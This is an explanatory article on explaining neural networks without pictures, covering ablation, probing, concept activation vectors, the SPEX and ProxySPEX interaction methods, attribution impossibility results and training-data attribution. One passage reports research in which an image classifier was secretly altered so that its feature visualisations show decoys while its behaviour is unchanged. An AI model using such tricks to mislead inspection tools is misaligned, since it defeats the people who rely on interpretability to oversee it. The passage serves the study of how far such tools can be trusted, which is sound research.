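# Explaining deep neural networks without visualisation: inputs, internal units and training data

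## What a non-visual explanation of a neural network is

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The input may encode the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, and the output may be scores for "zebra" and "horse", or for every word that could come next. People write the outline of the program, but a training procedure sets the millions or billions of constants that determine its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, points out that designers choose how a network learns but not what it learns. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what a network has learned.

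The best-known explanations of neural networks are pictures, such as heat maps laid over photographs. An explanation can also be a score for two words acting together, a sentence describing what a neuron responds to, a diagram of the steps between prompt and answer, or a list of the training documents that influenced an output.

### The parts of a network

A deep network computes in layers, each of which takes the output of the layer before. The smallest part, the neuron, multiplies each incoming number by a constant called a weight, adds the results and one more constant, and applies a simple non-linear rule to the total, such as replacing negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. The activations of a whole layer form a list, which researchers often treat as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A concept may then correspond to a direction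 in that space rather than to a single neuron. The last layer produces a raw score, or logit, for each possible output, and a final step converts the logits into probabilities.

Training starts from random weights. The program runs on an example, compares its output with the right answer and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output was. It then uses calculus to compute the gradient, which is how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over many examples. Training does not require a neuron to stand for anything a person could name, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

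Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, a design that keeps a running list of numbers for each word or word fragment in the text. Every layer reads these lists and adds something to them:

final list = starting list + everything the attention heads added + everything the neuron layers added

An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it weights the other positions it can draw on and copies over a mixture of what they hold. The neuron layers work on each position separately. Barez and colleagues describe them as transforming information and often retrieving facts. Because the contributions of heads and neuron layers add up, researchers can isolate what one head wrote and test what happens without it, though removing it also changes what later layers do. "Unit" is a general word for a neuron, a head or another internal component.

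### Why pictures were not enough

A saliency map colours the pixels of one photograph by their influence on the output. A common method computes the gradient of a logit with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the score for "zebra" would change if the pixel changed slightly. The map may highlight the animal's flank without showing whether the stripes mattered, or the colour, or the stripes only in combination with the grass behind them. Each map also covers only one photograph, so anyone who wants to know how the network recognises zebras in general has to look through many maps and form an impression. Some kinds of map look much the same even when the network's weights are random.

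Feature visualisation is a method for explaining a network's units. It starts from random noise and adjusts the image step by step to activate a chosen unit as strongly as possible. For a time, these images supplied much of the field's intuition about what networks learn. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) tested how reliable they are.

Researchers first altered Inception-V1, an image classifier, to make its visualisations misleading. They added a circuit of six units, one of which distinguished natural photographs from synthetic images and switched the others accordingly. The altered network had a unit that responded to feathers in photographs but produced a doughnut when visualised. A variant produced the Mona Lisa. Making this change to the entire last layer reduced accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

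Altering a network takes someone with access to it and a motive, so the check on an unaltered Inception-V1 matters more. If a visualisation of the "cat" output explains how the network handles cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations it caused were about as unlike those of cat photographs as the activations caused by photographs of other things. The similarity rose only in the last third.

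Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, for a network about which nothing else is known, no way of reading a visualisation can guarantee a better prediction of a unit's activation than guessing halfway between its lowest and highest values. A visualisation approximates the input at which the activation peaks, and knowing where a function peaks gives very little information about its values elsewhere. This is a worst-case result, so a particular picture may still be informative. They advised using visualisations to explore and looking for confirmation elsewhere.

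### Three places to look, and one operation

The cause of an output can lie in the input, in the internal units or in the training data. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, point out that one operation, ablation, serves for all three. Ablation means removing or blanking something and measuring how the output changes. For the input, the experimenter masks a word or a patch of the image. For a unit, the experimenter runs the network with that unit's activation replaced. For the training data, the experimenter trains the network again without certain examples and compares the two versions. With M standing for some measure of behaviour, such as the logit of the correct answer, the effect of a part S on an input x is

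effect of S on x = M(x) − M(x with S replaced)

Masking a word requires running the model once more, but leaving out a training example requires a new training run, so researchers working on large models mostly estimate the effect of training data by formula.

The formula does not specify what value replaces the unit's activation. Experimenters use zero, the unit's average activation over many inputs, or its activation on some other input (activation patching). These are different experiments because, if a unit's activation is never near zero in ordinary use, setting it to zero may disrupt the network simply because later layers have not received that value before.

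A null result is also hard to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes networks in which several pathways are each enough to produce a behaviour, so removing the pathway that was producing it changes nothing. The same problem arises with parts of the input. If either of two sentences in a prompt would be enough for the answer, ablating them one at a time gives both a score of zero. Ablating them together shows the interaction, an effect of several elements that differs from the sum of their separate effects.

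### Present or in use

Probes provide evidence that is easier to obtain and needs no ablation. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict some property from a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a review is favourable. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, reports that researchers have often taken a probe's success as a sign that the representations are good or that the information is easy to extract.

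Information can be present in the activations without affecting the output. A network that grades film reviews may encode the length of each review simply because length came in with the text, and a probe could recover it even if no later layer used it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probing measures whether information is available, not whether the model uses it.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) works through the distinction for a language model that refuses harmful requests.

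- Suppose the activations in some layer predict whether the model will refuse. That supports the claim that refusal is decodable from the layer. It does not support the claim that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer could be influencing both.
- Suppose an experimenter replaces those activations and the refusal rate changes. Now there is evidence of an effect under the conditions tested. It still falls short of showing that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the edit would hold up against a new trick for getting round refusals.
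- A claim about one prompt, that a certain change would have made the model refuse this time, needs stronger evidence again, and establishing it for one prompt does not carry it over to others.

The mistake Joshi and colleagues see most often is claiming more than the evidence supports. This causes practical problems. They cite cases in which a probe detected a property accurately, but pushing the activations along the same direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

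### Does "striped" matter to "zebra"?

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), an early method that shows both the appeal of explanations in words and the ways they can go wrong. A user supplies example images of a concept, and the method returns a number for how much that concept matters to one of the network's classes. The method works without retraining the network, even if the concept is not among its labels.

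For example, the concept might be "striped" and the class "zebra". The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and records the activations in one layer. The user then trains a linear classifier, called a probe, to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side.

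For each photograph of a zebra, the method then computes how the zebra logit would change if the layer's activations moved a tiny distance along the striped direction. This sensitivity is the dot product of the concept vector and the logit's gradient with respect to the activations. In an invented example, the layer has two neurons, the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8), and the zebra logit rises by 2 for each unit of the first neuron's activation and falls by 1 for each unit of the second's. The sensitivity is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, so a small move towards "striped" raises the zebra logit. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with positive sensitivity. A score near 1 means that moving towards the concept consistently raises the class's logit, and a score of 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect.

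Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, will yield some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with fresh random pictures, typically 500 times, and kept a concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5. In one layer of the network, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test.

TCAV was also tested on a case with a known answer. Four networks were trained on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with the class name written in the image, and each network saw a different proportion of wrong captions. Testing the networks on images without captions showed approximately which relied on the picture and which on the caption. TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps for some of the same networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing,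 and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

This is decent evidence that the output depends on the direction, but whether the direction means "striped" depends entirely on the pictures the user chose.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested that dependence in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022). They built vectors for the same 32 concepts in one scene-classification network, using two different collections of labelled images. Both sets of vectors detected their concepts reasonably well, but the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was below 0.1, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. When they used a simpler concept-based method to explain the network's "hockey arena" output, the explanation was in terms of grandstands, goals and ice rinks with one collection, and playthings and roads with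 the other.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) showed in *Explaining Explainability* that TCAV scores can mislead. They trained a network on synthetic images of coloured shapes in which only triangles were ever red. For the class "striped triangles", the concept "red" received a high TCAV score, as did "striped" and "triangle". But the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so it was probably not relying on colour. "Red" scored highly because its vector partly encoded "triangle". Scores could also conflict between layers, with the same concept appearing to favour a class in one layer and oppose it in the next.

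Nicolson and colleagues' medical example is the most worrying because the scores looked right. In a network that detects melanoma, irregular skin structures scored high for malignancy, as a dermatologist would expect. But with random images as the contrast set, the classifiers used to derive the concept vectors were only 50–65% accurate. When the researchers instead used images that lacked the concept, accuracy improved, but vectors for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were similar, probably because they now shared a contrast set. They concluded that neither version could give meaningful scores.

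The choice of random pictures can also change the score. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) warn that a user may get 0.7 on one run, which suggests an effect, and 0.5 on the next, which suggests none. They proved that the vector's variance halves each time the number of random pictures doubles. The score often remains unstable, however, because it counts only whether each photograph's sensitivity is positive or negative, and sensitivities close to zero keep changing sign. Averaging over many runs helps, as Kim and colleagues had recommended.

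The significance test could not have caught the red triangles or the blood vessels, because it varies the random pictures but keeps the concept pictures fixed. It screens out noise but does not detect a direction that is stable and mislabelled.

### Four questions for any explanation

Barez and colleagues propose judging work on network internals by faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and usefulness to people. Four questions cover much of this, and they apply equally to explanations based on the input or the training data.

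- Does the explanation predict behaviour that it was not fitted to? Butler and colleagues measure faithfulness this way, by how accurately an explanation predicts the model's output under ablations it has not met. People can make the predictions too. When Ramaswamy and colleagues gave participants explanations built from eight concepts, they predicted a model's output correctly 64.8% of the time, against 60.0% for participants who saw only example images, and individual results varied so widely that the gap means little.

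- Does intervening on it work? If the explanation names a unit, removing the unit should damage the behaviour, keeping it while blanking the rest should preserve much of the behaviour, and unrelated behaviour should stay largely as it was. An explanation can pass the first of these tests and fail the others.

- Does it beat a control? Removing random units may do nearly as much damage as removing the named ones. The control has to match the claim, as the red triangles show. Another is the random-weight control, which applies the same method to an untrained copy of the network. Méloux and colleagues recommend it but call it a very low bar: an explanation that fails it is in trouble, and one that passes may still be wrong.

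- Can someone else reproduce it? A second team will use other examples, other random starting points and other settings. There is a deeper version of this problem, which Méloux and colleagues regard as the common root of many failures in the field. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence fits it and no other, and two careful teams may each find an explanation that fits the same evidence while contradicting the other's.

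## Word combinations that mislead a language model

The trolley problem is a puzzle in ethics in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses a rewritten version with no dilemma, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people and pulling the lever might strain a muscle because "you haven't yet stretched". When asked whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true or false, GPT-4o mini, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2024, wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

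SHAP, a widely used method that scores each word of a prompt separately, gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". Butler and colleagues report that replacing the word with "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect on the answer, which suggests that the word alone was not the problem. A better explanation involved four words acting together, which separate scores for single words cannot represent.

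### What a score for one word measures

Scoring words first requires turning the model's behaviour into a single number. The value function f takes a set of words and returns this number when only those words remain in the prompt and a placeholder for an unknown word replaces each of the others. For the trolley question, Kang and colleagues used the log-probability of "True" minus the log-probability of "False", so a higher value means the model gives more probability to the right answer relative to the wrong one. They masked words in the story but not in the question. When a model writes free text, they measure how probable its original answer is after masking.

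SHAP estimates Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are words. Start with every word masked, restore the words one at a time in a random order, and note how much f changes when each word comes back. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

Shapley value of word i = average over all orders of [f(words before i, and i) − f(words before i)]

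The Shapley values of all the words add up to f(all words) − f(no words), a property called completeness.

Kang and colleagues illustrate the weakness with a sentence from a film review, "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose that f is a model's score for how favourable a review is, and that only two of the words affect the score.

| Words left in place | f |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "never" alone | −1 |
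| "fails" alone | −1 |
| both | +2 |

If "never" comes back first, the score moves from 0 to −1, a change of −1. If it comes back after "fails", the score moves from −1 to +2, a change of +3. The average is +1, and the same sum gives +1 for "fails". Both words therefore look mildly favourable, although each of them alone lowers the score. The interaction between them, by contrast, is large:

interaction = f(both) − f("never") − f("fails") + f(neither) = 2 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 4

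In a longer text, this quantity depends on which other words are present, so an interaction index averages it over many contexts. The Shapley interaction index gives every context size the same total weight, while the Banzhaf index gives every context the same weight. Other indices cover larger groups of words, but they must examine every group up to a chosen size. The trolley story has 47 words, which form 178,365 groups of four, and a 100-word prompt has about 75 million groups of five. Kang and colleagues note that existing benchmarks for such methods stop at about 20 input parts.

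### How SPEX searches for combinations

SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, starts from an exact way of rewriting the value function. Let m be a list of ones and zeros that describes a mask, with 1 for a word left in place and 0 for a masked word. Let k be a similar list that describes a group of words, with 1 for each member. Then

f(m) = sum over k of (−1)^(m·k) F(k)

Here m·k counts how many of the group's words remain in the prompt. The number F(k), called a Fourier coefficient, is added to the sum if that count is even and subtracted if it is odd. In the invented example, F is 0 for the empty group, −0.5 for "never", −0.5 for "fails" and 1 for the pair. With both words present, the single-word coefficients are subtracted and the pair's is added, so f = 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2, as in the table.

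The rewriting does not reduce the work by itself, since 47 words have about 140 trillion coefficients. The work can be reduced because in practice most coefficients are close to zero, and the large ones usually involve fewer than five words. Kang and colleagues choose the masks carefully to find the large coefficients without checking each candidate.

1. They draw eight random patterns, each marking about half of the words, and combine the patterns in every possible way to get 256 masks. They run the model on each mask and apply a Fourier transform to the 256 outputs. This gives 256 sums, each of which adds together a great many coefficients. Because few coefficients are large, many of the sums contain only one that matters.

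2. They run the same 256 masks again after flipping a chosen set of words, so that the masked ones reappear and the others disappear. A coefficient changes sign if the flipped set contains an odd number of its group's words. Flipping "never" alone would reverse the sign of the coefficient for "never" and "fails", and flipping both words would leave it unchanged.

3. The record of sign changes over many flips identifies the group. Flipping the words one by one would also work in principle, but it would take as many flips as there are words, and a single misread sign would give the wrong group. Kang and colleagues instead take the flips from a BCH code, an error-correcting code that engineers use to recover messages from noisy channels. The number of flips then grows only with the logarithm of the number of words, and a standard decoding algorithm can recover the group even if some of the signs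 are wrong.

4. They estimate the size of the coefficient, subtract it from every sum that contains it, and look again, because a sum that held two large coefficients now holds one. They use three independent sets of patterns so that groups that collide in one set are likely to separate in another.

The method produces a surrogate, a short formula that predicts the model's output for any mask. This takes 3 × 256 runs of the model for each flip, plus the same number without a flip. At the settings of the main experiments, the total is 27,648 runs for a prompt as long as the trolley story and 43,008 for one of 1,000 to 2,000 words. The total rises slowly with prompt length, but it is high for explaining one answer to one prompt.

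In the trolley story, SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model has overfitted to the original puzzle. Butler and colleagues then replaced all four words with synonyms, and the failure rate fell to nearly zero.

This is better evidence than a good fit to masked prompts, because the method had never used synonyms and the new prompt was ordinary English. However, Butler and colleagues do not report a control that replaces four other words, or only three of these four, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from this combination and how much from changing more of the text. The experiment also does not show that the fault came from training on the original puzzle.

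The explanation does not carry over to Llama 3.2 3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. It answered the same question correctly in only 11.8% of 1,000 attempts, but SPEX picked out different words. It found an interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet", and gave negative scores to many single words in the last sentence. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to only 20.8%, so most of the failure had some other cause.

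### How well the surrogate predicts

Kang and colleagues score the surrogate's faithfulness as R² over 10,000 new random masks for each input:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations of f from its mean)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The tests used 160 film reviews and 100 questions each from HotpotQA and DROP. For the reviews, the explained model was DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and the input parts were words. Llama 3.2 3B-Instruct answered the questions. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the input parts were sentences. DROP questions require counting, sorting or adding up details in a passage, and the input parts were words.

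| Texts | Input parts | SPEX | Best single-part method | Best other interaction method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | too costly |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | too costly |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | too costly |

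Kang and colleagues report that SPEX improves on single-part methods by up to 20% on long inputs. On short inputs, methods that enumerate every group do about as well as SPEX and sometimes better, but SPEX still runs on inputs too long for them. The gain on long DROP passages is small, and an R² of 0.48 leaves about half the variation unexplained.

SHAP scored below zero on most of these texts, and −17.31 on the longest reviews. The comparison is a little unfair to SHAP, since Shapley values are meant to add up to the output on the full text, not to predict outputs under random masks.

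HotpotQA also allows a comparison with people, because annotators marked the sentences needed for each answer. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than the other interaction methods did, with far fewer runs. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-sentence interaction was exactly the three the annotators had marked. This is encouraging, although a model need not use the same sentences a person would.

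### Fewer runs through decision trees

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the number of runs to about a tenth for the same faithfulness. They relied on a regularity they call hierarchy: if a group of words has a large coefficient, its smaller subgroups tend to have large ones too. To measure it, they ran SPEX on film reviews and captioned images until R² passed 0.9, then removed one member at a time from each group with one of the largest coefficients. On average, more than 80% of the remaining subgroups also had coefficients among the largest.

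ProxySPEX masks words at random, rather than in patterns set by a code, and runs the model on the masked text. It then fits gradient-boosted trees to the model's outputs. These are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. A formula converts the fitted trees into Fourier coefficients, and the method keeps only the largest, since about 200 are enough.

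Hierarchy matters because a decision tree splits on one word at a time, choosing the split that gives the largest immediate improvement. In the invented example, the average score is 0.5 when "never" is present and −0.5 when it is absent, so splitting on "never" helps. Within the branch where "never" is present, adding "fails" then moves the score from −1 to +2. If the score were instead +1 with both words or neither, and −1 with exactly one, the average would be 0 whether or not "never" was present, and splitting on it would bring no immediate improvement. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness with an artificial function made of ten five-word coefficients that had no accompanying subgroups, on which the trees did poorly.

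On real data, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a linear model that scores each part separately. For a 100-word text, the experiments used roughly 1,300 to 5,300 runs, where SPEX needs about 20,000. The reduction in time was smaller because fitting the trees also takes time. ProxySPEX was about three times faster than SPEX on the film reviews and five times faster on the captioned images. Butler and colleagues also applied the algorithm to training images and to attention heads, with each image or head in place of a word.

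### One behaviour, several lists of interactions

The phrase "an interaction among four words" is ambiguous, because the interactions depend on the building blocks used to describe the function. SPEX builds f out of parities, which register whether the number of words present is odd or even. Most people have an AND in mind, an effect that appears when all the words are present and not otherwise. Let a and b be 1 when "never" and "fails" are present and 0 when they are masked. The function "both present" is a single AND interaction, a × b. Written in parities it needs four coefficients:

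a × b = ¼ − ¼(−1)^a − ¼(−1)^b + ¼(−1)^(a+b)

When both words are present, all four terms contribute +¼, so the total is 1. When one or neither is present, two terms contribute +¼ and two contribute −¼, so the total is 0. An AND of four words needs sixteen parity coefficients. In the other direction, a single parity coefficient for two words becomes four terms, 1 − 2a − 2b + 4ab. Using OR as the building block gives a different list of coefficients.

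All of these lists reproduce f exactly, so measuring f cannot show which one is right, which is a mild form of the identifiability problem. But the lists suggest different experiments. If the trolley story contained only a negative four-word parity, masking one of the words would help, but masking two would bring the trouble back because the count would be even again. If it contained only a negative four-word AND, masking any one word would remove the trouble.

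The synonym tests don't fully fit either explanation. Under a strict AND, replacing "trolley" alone should have broken the combination, but it had little effect. Perhaps "tram" next to "pulling" and "lever" still resembles the original puzzle closely enough. If so, the model responds to something broader than these particular words, and masking words alone cannot identify what that is.

Kang and colleagues chose parities because a small error in a measured output stays small in the parity coefficients, while converting them to AND scores can amplify it. The AND score for a group of four is 16 times the sum of the parity coefficients of every group that contains it, so any error in that sum is also multiplied by 16.

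Using parities as the building block also affects the evidence for hierarchy, because an AND interaction then has a coefficient of equal size for every subgroup of its inputs. Much of the hierarchy that Butler and colleagues observed may therefore come from writing ordinary "all present" effects in this notation. The trees can still use this hierarchy, but it is weaker evidence that the network builds large combinations out of smaller ones.

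Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when sparsity does not hold, which can happen even with the notation fixed. A sparse surrogate can still have many coefficients for a person to read. The surrogate used an average of about 370 coefficients for film reviews of 8 to 15 words and about 82 for the longest reviews.

### Masked text, real text and an impossibility theorem

Nearly all random masks replace about half of a prompt's words with placeholders, which produces text unlike anything a person would type. For a 100-word prompt, about 96% of random masks leave between 40 and 60 words in place. The full prompt is only one of 2^100 possible masks, so it has practically no effect on R². A surrogate can therefore score well on heavily masked text and still be wrong about what happens when a single word changes.

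Kang and colleagues ran a second test that stays closer to the original. They used each method to choose a few input parts to mask, then measured how much the output changed. On long inputs, masking the parts SPEX chose changed the output more than masking those chosen by single-part methods. However, the test replaces words with placeholders rather than other words.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves how much such a comparison can miss between its two ends. The theorem covers methods that give each input part one score and are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on a baseline, the reference inputs that stand for "nothing there". It is linear if the scores for a sum of functions equal the sums of the scores for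 each function. SHAP satisfies both properties.

Suppose two models each take a single number as input, and both output 0 at the baseline input of 0 and 5 at the actual input of 10. Completeness requires the input's score to be 5 for both models. The first model's output may rise steadily from 0 to 5, while the second's may rise to 6 at an input of 9 and fall back to 5 at 10. A slight increase in the input would then raise the first output and, if the fall continues, lower the second, even though the scores are the same.

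The theorem applies when the input part varies over a continuous range, the question concerns an interval around its actual value, and the baseline lies outside that interval. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the interval with compensating behaviour outside it, a condition neural networks easily meet. Under these conditions, no rule for answering the question from the scores is guaranteed to beat a coin toss. In the worst case, its rates of correct "yes" answers and correct "no" answers add up to at most 1. It may do better in typical cases.

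Strictly, the theorem does not apply to SPEX, because a word is either present or masked, with no continuous range between, and SPEX scores groups as well as single words. A complete and exact list of coefficients would determine f for every mask. The theorem's reasoning still applies to inputs that masking cannot produce. Knowing the output with "trolley" and the output with a placeholder does not determine the output with "tram", however many interactions the method includes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on relevant inputs, which can outperform more elaborate attribution methods. Replacing the four words with synonyms was an experiment of this sort, and SPEX helped identify which words to try.

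*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of single input parts can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the parts are strongly correlated. The proof assumes only that there are equally good models that rank the parts differently, so a ranking taken from one trained model may change when the model is retrained.

### Which interactions networks learn

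If interaction scores reflect something real about a model, they should agree with independently known facts about language. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (Singhvi, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested this by measuring interactions between pairs of words in Wikipedia text. It used GPT-2, an early language model that predicts the next word, and BERT, which fills in missing words. Pairs inside fixed expressions interacted more than other pairs at the same distance. The effect was stronger for idioms such as "close call", whose meaning does not follow from the separate words, than for phrases such as "near miss", whose words keep their usual meaning. In GPT-2, pairs that were grammatically close also interacted more, but the correlations with grammatical distance were weak, between −0.05 and −0.09 where they were reliable. BERT showed no consistent pattern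 of this kind.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, studied how the interaction between two input parts depends on the amount of context. For each pair, they kept a given number of the other parts in place and averaged the interaction over all contexts of that size. They call this number the order of the interaction. (Kang and colleagues use "order" for the number of parts that interact, so the two sets of results do not conflict.) In image classifiers, text models, and networks for 3D shapes and tabular data, interactions were strong with almost no context or almost all of it, and weak in between.

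Deng and colleagues attribute the dip to the number of contexts of each size. A pair has one empty context and one full context, but an enormous number of half-full ones. The half-full contexts pull the weights in inconsistent directions during training, which weakens the learning signal. Networks trained to favour small contexts generalised better and were more resistant to deliberately misleading inputs, while those trained to favour large contexts fitted their training data more closely.

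Part of the dip may come from averaging over a huge number of varied contexts, which lets positive and negative effects cancel. A weak average can therefore hide strong interactions in particular contexts. Whatever the cause, random masking of the kind ProxySPEX uses leaves about half of the words in place, which is the range where Deng and colleagues found the weakest average interactions. The interactions that matter for the answer to a complete prompt may be stronger than an average over half-masked versions suggests.

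## Training examples that act together

Testing each reduced version of a training set takes a whole training run, whereas each masked version of the trolley story took only one run of the model. Repeated training is still practical for a small image classifier. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained hundreds of thousands of copies of one classifier, each on a different random half of its training images.

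The classifier was a ResNet-9, a small version of a common image-recognition network. The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as frogs, ships and cats. It has 50,000 photographs for training and 10,000 for testing.

### Predicting a prediction

Take one test photograph of a cat. Its margin is the logit for "cat" minus the highest logit for any other class, so a network with a positive margin gets the photograph right. A datamodel is a function that predicts this margin from a list of 50,000 ones and zeros, with a 1 for each training image that went into training and a 0 for each one left out. It takes no account of what the images show. Ilyas and colleagues used the simplest possible form:

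predicted margin = constant + sum of the weights of the included images

They fitted it in four steps.

1. They drew a random half of the training images and trained a network on it from scratch, then repeated this 300,000 times.
2. They recorded every network's margin on the test photograph. The same networks served for all the other test photographs, so a second datamodel needed no further training.
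3. They chose the weights that best fitted the recorded margins, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The penalty matters a great deal. Without it, a fit to 300,000 networks predicted new cases worse than a penalised fit to 10,000.
4. They checked the predictions on random halves that the fit had not used.

The predicted margins correlated above 0.99 with the actual ones, averaged over 100 networks trained on the same half of the training set. Part of that correlation arises because the figure pools many test photographs, some of which are easy and others hard whichever half the network sees. But the relationship also held within single photographs. In a harder test, Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 chosen training images, retrained, and compared the change in margin with the predicted change. The correlation was 0.96, although the datamodels had been fitted only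 to random halves.

The weights also identified small sets of images on which a prediction depended. For a fifth of the 300 test photographs, removing fewer than 40 of the 50,000 training images was enough to make the network misclassify the photograph. The best rival method gave an estimate of over 600 images. Retraining without the chosen images confirmed the misclassification for more than 90% of the photographs.

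### What retraining settles and what it costs

Retraining a network without an example shows what the training procedure produces when that example is missing. Methods that need less computation, including influence functions, estimate this result by applying a formula to one or a few trained networks, but retraining is the only way to check the estimate.

Even so, a datamodel describes the average behaviour of networks from many training runs, rather than the behaviour of any one network. Runs on identical data give different networks because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Someone who wants to know why one network made a particular mistake therefore learns only what networks trained in the same way tend to do.

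Each ResNet took about 17 seconds to train on one A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. A machine with eight A100s trained 40,000 networks a day, so 300,000 would take about a week. Including runs on smaller and larger subsets, the total for CIFAR-10 was over three million networks. Training a large language model even a hundred times is not feasible. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) describes datamodels as an "oracle" of sorts, because they are accurate but often require too much computation to use.

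### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues had built an attribution method that needed less computation, and they wanted a way to test it. Researchers had often just checked whether the top-ranked training images resembled the test image. Park and colleagues considered this subjective and unreliable, since two images can look alike without one having much influence on a network's output for the other. They instead proposed the linear datamodeling score, which compares a method's predictions with the results of actual retraining.

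To test an attribution method, researchers draw random subsets of the training data and train networks on each. The method's prediction of the output for each subset is the sum of the scores it gave to the examples in that subset. Researchers then rank the subsets by predicted output and by actual output, and compute the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

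In an invented example, a method gives four training images, A, B, C and D, the scores 5, 2, 1 and −1 for one test photograph.

| Images trained on | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Actual margin | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 7 | 1 | 2.1 | 2 |
| A, C | 6 | 2 | 2.6 | 1 |
| B, C | 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 3 |
| C, D | 0 | 4 | −0.4 | 4 |

Two subsets each differ by one place between the two rankings. With n subsets, the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n³ − n), which here is 1 − (6 × 2) / (4³ − 4) = 0.8. The reported score is the average of this correlation over many test photographs.

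This test became the standard because it checks every method against the same real experiment and works for any method that gives one number per training example, on any scale. It requires 100 to 500 retrained networks, far fewer than fitting a datamodel does, and researchers can reuse those networks to test every other method. When Park and colleagues ran the test, several popular methods did badly on neural networks, including some whose top-ranked examples had looked convincing.

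The score has a problem with noise, however. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how much of the variation in margins comes from the choice of subset and how much from the randomness of training. For a typical test photograph in the CIFAR-10 case, the variance due to randomness was 3.43 times the variance due to the subset. If each subset's margin is an average over R training runs, then

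measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + 3.43/R)

With one training run per subset, a method that predicted the average outcome perfectly would score only about 0.48. With five runs, which is common practice, it would score about 0.77. (The formula is for ordinary correlation, but the rank version differed by at most about 0.02 in the paper's tests.) A method with a published score of 0.4 may therefore be better than its score implies, and two scores are comparable only if they come from the same number of runs. The noise was much smaller for two fine-tuned language models, with ratios of 0.19 and 0.39, probably because every run started from the same pretrained network.

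Vary and colleagues train at least two networks on each subset, use the disagreement between them to estimate the noise, and subtract it. This reproduced the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer training runs. Their method does not address a second problem, which is that the score adds up one number per example.

### Redundant pairs and synergistic pairs

As with two words, the interaction between two training images is the margin with both, minus the margin with each alone, plus the margin with neither. In another invented example, one pair is two nearly identical photographs of a white cat. The photographs in the other pair help only when used together, perhaps because they mark out a boundary between cats and dogs.

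| Images included | Margin, near-duplicates | Margin, complementary images |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| either one alone | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| both | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| interaction | −0.7 | +0.7 |

The near-duplicates are redundant, meaning that their combined effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects, while the complementary images are synergistic, meaning that their combined effect is larger than that sum.

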